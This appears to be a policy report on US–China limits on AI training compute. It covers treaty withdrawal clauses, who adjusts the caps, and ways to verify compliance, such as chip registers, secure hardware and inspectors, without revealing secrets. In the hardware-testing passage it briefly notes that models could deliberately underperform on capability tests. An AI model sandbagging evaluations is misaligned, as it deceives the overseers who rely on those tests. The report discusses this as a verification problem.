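Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke considers an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begun building a data centre. If the notice period were longer than the construction time, the parties might still be bound by the limit when the outsider reached it. The fastest construction so far took about four months. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods.

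If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, and many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

Four months' notice makes sense when a state leaves in response to an outsider, but it gives less protection against the other party. Under a cap on training runs, both sides keep their chips, so a state that leaves could start an enormous run the day its notice ended, without building anything first. Short notice therefore helps whichever side has more chips ready to use.

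Scher and colleagues propose that a state give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it would have to give up or disable every cluster above 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would remove most of the benefit of leaving, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up this hardware before it left. A more realistic compromise would be 12 months' notice in general, and four months' when both sides' records show that an outsider is catching up.

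### Who controls the adjustments

The MIRI draft has no end date and gives most technical decisions to a permanent body. This body would test models from approved training runs to see what a given amount of compute could now produce. Its director could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two countries would also appoint the director, and could dismiss the director if both agreed.

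The tests would help, but the body would see only declared training runs that used approved methods. A state with a secret breakthrough could let the body conclude that nothing had changed. If the body discovered the breakthrough and lowered the cap, that state could veto the change a month later.

The draft also calls for a review conference every three years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, it would rise about 23-fold between conferences. A conference may also never happen. The 1936 naval treaty called for one in 1941, but by then Britain was at war.

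If the cap stays the same when the two sides can't agree, the effective limit still rises, and a state that wants a higher limit only has to block any change. If the cap instead falls automatically, that state has to persuade the other to stop the fall.

| Way of changing the limit | Who measures the need for change | Who can block a change | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nobody, after signing | Either side can refuse to revise it | The side whose methods beat the forecast |
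| Formula | Joint testers | Nobody openly, but either side can hide its methods | The side with better secret methods |
| Escalator of 1930 | Each party for itself | Nobody | Neither in the ratio, the leader in the size of the gap |
| Escalator of 1936 | Each party, followed by talks | Nobody, after three months | The side that can build faster |
| Technical body in the MIRI draft | The body's staff | The United States or China, after 30 days at most | The side that gains from the existing cap |
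| Expiry and a new conference | The parties | Either side | The side that expects to win a race |

The United States now has more chips and a better supply of new ones, so it would probably gain from high caps, short notice and an early expiry date. China might accept those terms if it expected to overtake the United States before the agreement ended, but it would be gambling on Huawei's progress. China has more reason to ask for a falling cap, and for an escalator that preserves the ratio instead of letting both sides build freely.

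The two governments could reduce the scope for capture by giving the technical body discretion only within fixed bounds. The cap could halve every eight months by default, and the body could speed this up to every four months without anyone's approval. Halving every four months would offset an eightfold annual gain in efficiency. Raising the cap, or halting its fall, would need both governments' consent. The United States might object to giving an international body that much power over its companies, but it would at least know the worst case in advance.

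Under this arrangement, the cap would still eventually fall low enough for small clusters to reach it. It would fall to 10²² FLOP after nearly four and a half years at the default rate, or a little over two at the faster rate. Sixteen H100s could then reach it in a week. The parties would therefore have to slow algorithmic research, monitor much smaller clusters or accept that the cap no longer restrained anyone willing to cheat.

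## Verifying the limits without exposing secrets

Inspectors who check an AI limit will learn more than whether a state is complying. An official who counts chips in a rival's data centre also learns where the building is, how much power it draws and perhaps who uses it. Other weapons have raised the same problem, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms.

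In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states resist inspections because they can also help the inspecting state to attack. Fear of secret cheating is the more familiar explanation for why arms control is rare, but they consider it incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping a limit by letting the other side look. If both states would save money by arming less, something other than fear of cheating must stop them from allowing inspections.

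### The transparency–security tradeoff

In their basic model, state A monitors and state B may arm. (An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results also hold when both can arm.) Each round has four steps:

1. A either acts against B, through war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to let A's monitors in, and accepts or rejects the offer.
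3. If B accepts, it can secretly spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ.
4. If B's attempt succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has let the monitors in.

Without a deal, B arms because a stronger B can demand more, and A may attack or build up its own forces in response. A deal saves both sides these costs. Call the saving S. B will keep the deal if

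δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

As before, δ is the weight on the next round, and G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it. The left side is what B risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Detection therefore has to be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk for B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

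Their security requirement limits how much the monitors can learn. Let W be what A could get by fighting B while the monitors have access. If W is too high, A can't credibly promise not to attack, and B will shut the monitors out. An open deal therefore also needs

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

N is what B could get from a war once it had armed, and V is what B would get with no deal and no new arms. The left side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal, including the current round's stakes of 1. The right side is the total the states have to divide.

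Suppose δ is 0.99, so the stakes are worth a total of 100. War now would give each side 45 and destroy the remaining 10. A secret attempt to arm would reduce B's payoff by 1 and have a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeded, B could get 85 from a war. Suppose also that A's monitors reduce B's prospects in war by as much as they improve A's.

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | Chance needed to deter B | A's value from war | Result |
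|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own intelligence | 30% | 62% | 45 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 70% | 67% | 47 | Deal |
| Inspections anywhere | 95% | 80% | 52 | No deal, because A could exploit what it learned |

In this example, a deal can work only if A's value from war doesn't exceed about 48. If every inspection good enough to deter B pushed it above that, no level of monitoring would work, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

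In the model, a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing useful for war, however tempting it is to cheat, because A would see B start to arm and could respond as it would have without an agreement. But Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is too short for B to arm very much. That assumption fits building data centres fairly well, but not starting a huge training run on existing chips.

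### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended them by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. Inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that guarded him, because the same office had concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

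Between the world wars, governments could count each other's battleships using spies and press reports, so the Washington treaty needed no inspectors. Armies and aircraft were harder to check, partly because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since the Allies had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. But Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and officials feared that if inspectors revealed the shortages, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

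Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites, which let each side count missile silos without visiting them. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to find. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty on these missiles allowed intrusive but more limited inspections. The negotiators had also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

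These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. They note that the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure includes arming that better inspections might not have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also overstate how well spies could check naval limits. Battleships were easy to count but hard to measure, and in 1938 the United States could not prove that Japan was building oversized ones.

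Some talks failed for other reasons. At Geneva in 1927 the naval powers could have counted each other's cruisers, but couldn't agree on how many each should have. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that states seek advantage from arms control agreements as well as stability and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it without paying for an arms race. That is true if both sides expect the same result from the race, but American and Chinese leaders may not. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make an agreement possible.

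### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

In 2023 Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe asked why the tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. They studied 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed over time. They compared the cases on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and on integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is riskier because it is usually close to other secrets.

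| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements were relatively easy to check (2 cases) | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections (16 cases) |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections (6 cases) | Drones, cyber weapons and later satellites: almost no agreements (5 cases) |

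A nuclear power programme is hard to tell apart from the early stages of a weapons programme, but inspectors who visit its plants learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they also thought inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but these limits were harder to verify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials thought that inspections close enough to show whether a spacecraft was a weapon would reveal too much about their other space systems.

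Vaynman and Volpe offer a different explanation for SALT I. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into silos, so American analysts could more easily tell them from space rockets, even without better satellites. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

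They expect AI to fall in the worst group, because military systems will look like civilian ones and both will be widespread. They suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use such technologies than to limit who has them. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the harm is done. That would be a poor way to prevent a power shift, because the injured state might by then be too weak to respond.

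Their prediction for AI is also less certain than the historical pattern. They scored the technologies themselves, and some groups contain very few cases. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so their evidence doesn't directly cover AI chips. A limit on total compute would avoid one of the two problems, since inspectors can count chips without knowing their use. Such a limit would be closer to one on warships than to one on cyber weapons. But inspectors could still learn about other things in the building.

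### What each AI limit would expose

The main AI limits differ a good deal in what inspectors would need to see.

| Limit | What inspectors need to see | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sites, chip types, serial numbers and deliveries | Possible targets, suppliers and military holdings |
| Data-centre power | Grid connections, meters and cooling equipment | Weak points in the power supply and periods of heavy use |
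| Compute per training run | What the chips did, for how long, and evidence that the records are true | Training methods, model designs and release plans |
| Tested capability | The model's answers, and sometimes its internal workings | Hacking abilities, weaknesses and possibly the model itself |
| Banned research | Researchers, records and experiments | Unpublished methods, classified projects and key scientists |

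Counting chips exposes the least about AI itself, because an inspector can check serial numbers without seeing a model or any data. A full list of sites would help an attacker choose targets, but rivals can already find the largest data centres in satellite images. Chips on military bases or in intelligence agencies are the most sensitive, because counting them could reveal other secrets.

Limits on electricity use have similar risks. Outside observers can estimate how much a large site uses, but a precise reading requires a meter at the site. A detailed record from the meter could show when a company began a major training run. Monthly totals would reveal less and would be enough to check a limit on gigawatts.

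Training runs are harder to verify because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors receive the developer's code and access to its data, so each inspection could itself shift power. If American methods are several times as efficient as Chinese ones, Chinese inspectors could learn methods that China would otherwise have needed months to match. China would have less to lose from revealing its methods, but perhaps more from revealing military secrets.

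Capability tests don't have to reveal training methods, but a realistic hacking test reveals what a state could do with its model. If the model breaks into a system through a previously unknown flaw, the tester also learns about the flaw.

Research bans create the worst tradeoff between verification and secrecy. A few people can do important work without a large building, so inspectors would need to question scientists and read their notes. The scientists best able to explain a banned project might also know about legal military ones, so a government could keep inspectors away from people who had broken no rule, much as Iraq did.

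Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, because outsiders can already learn a lot about them. Much of the United States' AI hardware belongs to companies that publish accounts and talk to journalists, while outsiders have to piece together China's total. The United States would therefore probably gain more from inspections that count chips, and China more from inspections of American training methods.

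### Ways to reveal less

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no large undeclared stock. The first check mainly risks exposing models and methods, while the second can lead inspectors to military sites.

**Satellites and power records** help with the second job, and a state can use them without its rival's consent. Satellites can find large data centres and show roughly how big they are, and both governments had this capability in 2026. Satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

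**Chip registers.** A register would track each chip from the factory to its owner and through later sales. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so most new chips could be registered at a single source. The two governments would need to see only a chip's type and location. Registering existing chips would be harder. No joint register existed in 2026, although manufacturers' records provided a starting point. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require advanced chips to report their location.

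**Hardware that reports limited facts.** Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version of this idea for AI, called the flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's work. The processors in a data centre could combine their records and report that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it.

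If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys that make its reports believable. The design would be public so that both governments could examine it, but they would also have to trust the factories. The same hardware could also enforce rules, as in the proposal for a mutual veto.

Chip makers already sell some of the necessary security features, but a state checking on a rival government needs stronger security than a company protecting data from criminals. Baker and colleagues expected that dishonest states could get around such hardware until after much more research and testing. They also describe devices that could monitor existing chips from outside by examining the data that passes between them or measuring their power use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a standard for proving that chips are only running existing models, and reports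 no known prototype that meets it.

Secure hardware could also run tests. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two sides could agree on the testing code in advance and run it where neither could alter it. The hardware would also need to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. The tester could then receive a score without the model itself. Models could still deliberately do badly on tests, which Petrie and colleagues regard as very difficult to check for while protecting secrets.

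People on both sides are interested in this approach. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's internal numbers or data. Amodo, a hardware company, also favours checking narrow claims this way in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Cryptography can protect a record from later changes, but someone still has to ensure that the record was true when the hardware made it.

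**A neutral body.** A trusted organisation could see everything and tell the two governments only whether each was complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would remove the tradeoff. In practice, a neutral body can be infiltrated, as when American intelligence got inside the United Nations body dealing with Iraq. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that every major power trusted. The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with nuclear inspections, but there was no equivalent for AI in 2026.

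**Embedded evaluators.** Inspectors could work inside AI companies and data centres for months, talking to staff and following projects. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such simple methods would make it very hard to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible if a company's staff cooperate. In the article's online discussion, one reader objected that governments would keep classified sites closed.

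Evaluators with that much access would also learn a lot about a company's methods. Evaluators from the company's own country could inspect those methods and share only their conclusions with the rival state, but the rival would then have to trust them. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test models, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. In 2026, no public arrangement allowed American and Chinese evaluators to work inside each other's companies.

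Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower protections easier to introduce than new hardware. No one knows how well these measures would work against a government determined to keep a secret. Their value depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

| Method | What it can check | What it leaves exposed | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large sites and their approximate size | Locations | In use |
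| Chip register | Who holds new chips | Locations and suppliers | Company records exist, but no joint system |
| Hardware that reports limited facts | How owners use declared chips | Little, if it is secure | Some components exist, but no proven treaty system |
| Neutral body | Most limits | Whatever its staff leak | Nuclear precedent only |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, tests and research | Methods and other projects | Testing at home, none between rivals |
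| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Scientists' knowledge of other work | Ready to introduce, uncertain results |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare for verification.

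An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore have had to rely at first on intelligence, company records and ordinary inspections. These could support a rough ratio of chips, but they would give much weaker assurance about training runs and very little about research.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

Suppose a state has a thousand undeclared chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

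| Undeclared chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Share of a stock of 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5% |

A cap that fell over time would shorten these periods further. A thousand chips may also be hard to detect, since Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

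Nobody knows how quickly monitors would find such a cluster. If they had a 20 percent chance each month, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of catching the thousand-chip run before it finished. A hundred-chip run would last long enough to raise that chance to 88 percent, but a smaller cluster would probably be harder to find in any given month.

Governments must then decide what to do, which can take far longer. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but stayed in the treaty until 2019. NIPP (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control, argues that Washington is generally reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement.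 Rivals might react faster to an AI violation that frightened them, but 29 days would still leave very little time to confirm the evidence and agree on a response.

Missing one such run might not matter much to the balance of power, because both states already have models trained with far more compute. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons make less difference. A treaty that allows each state millions of chips can tolerate a larger error than one that tries to prevent any dangerous training run.

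Suppose the United States has 20 million chips and China has 2 million. China would have to secretly add about 220,000 chips to shift the ratio from 10:1 to 9:1. Those chips would need roughly 190 megawatts if they used as much power per chip as the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

A shift large enough to cause a war might take many more hidden chips. In Powell's model, if a war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a shift of up to about 11 percentage points need not cause one. If a state's chance of winning equalled its share of the chips, China would start at 9 percent and would need about 5 million chips to reach 20 percent. It would have to hide 3 million, more than its entire declared stock. The real relationship between chips and military strength is unknown, so this is only a rough guide to the scale.

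A much smaller violation could matter if it led to a new method. A thousand chips could run 200 AI workers at the earlier rate of five chips each, and many past discoveries needed far less hardware than that. If one of those workers found a way to make all of a state's declared chips several times as productive, the hidden cluster's size would be a poor measure of the danger. Better chip counts would not solve this problem. Research inspections might, but they are the inspections states have most reason to refuse.

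Inspectors also can't do much about an open violation, because a million declared chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. A ratio of installed compute at least leaves the other state with chips of its own, so it could start a run the same day.
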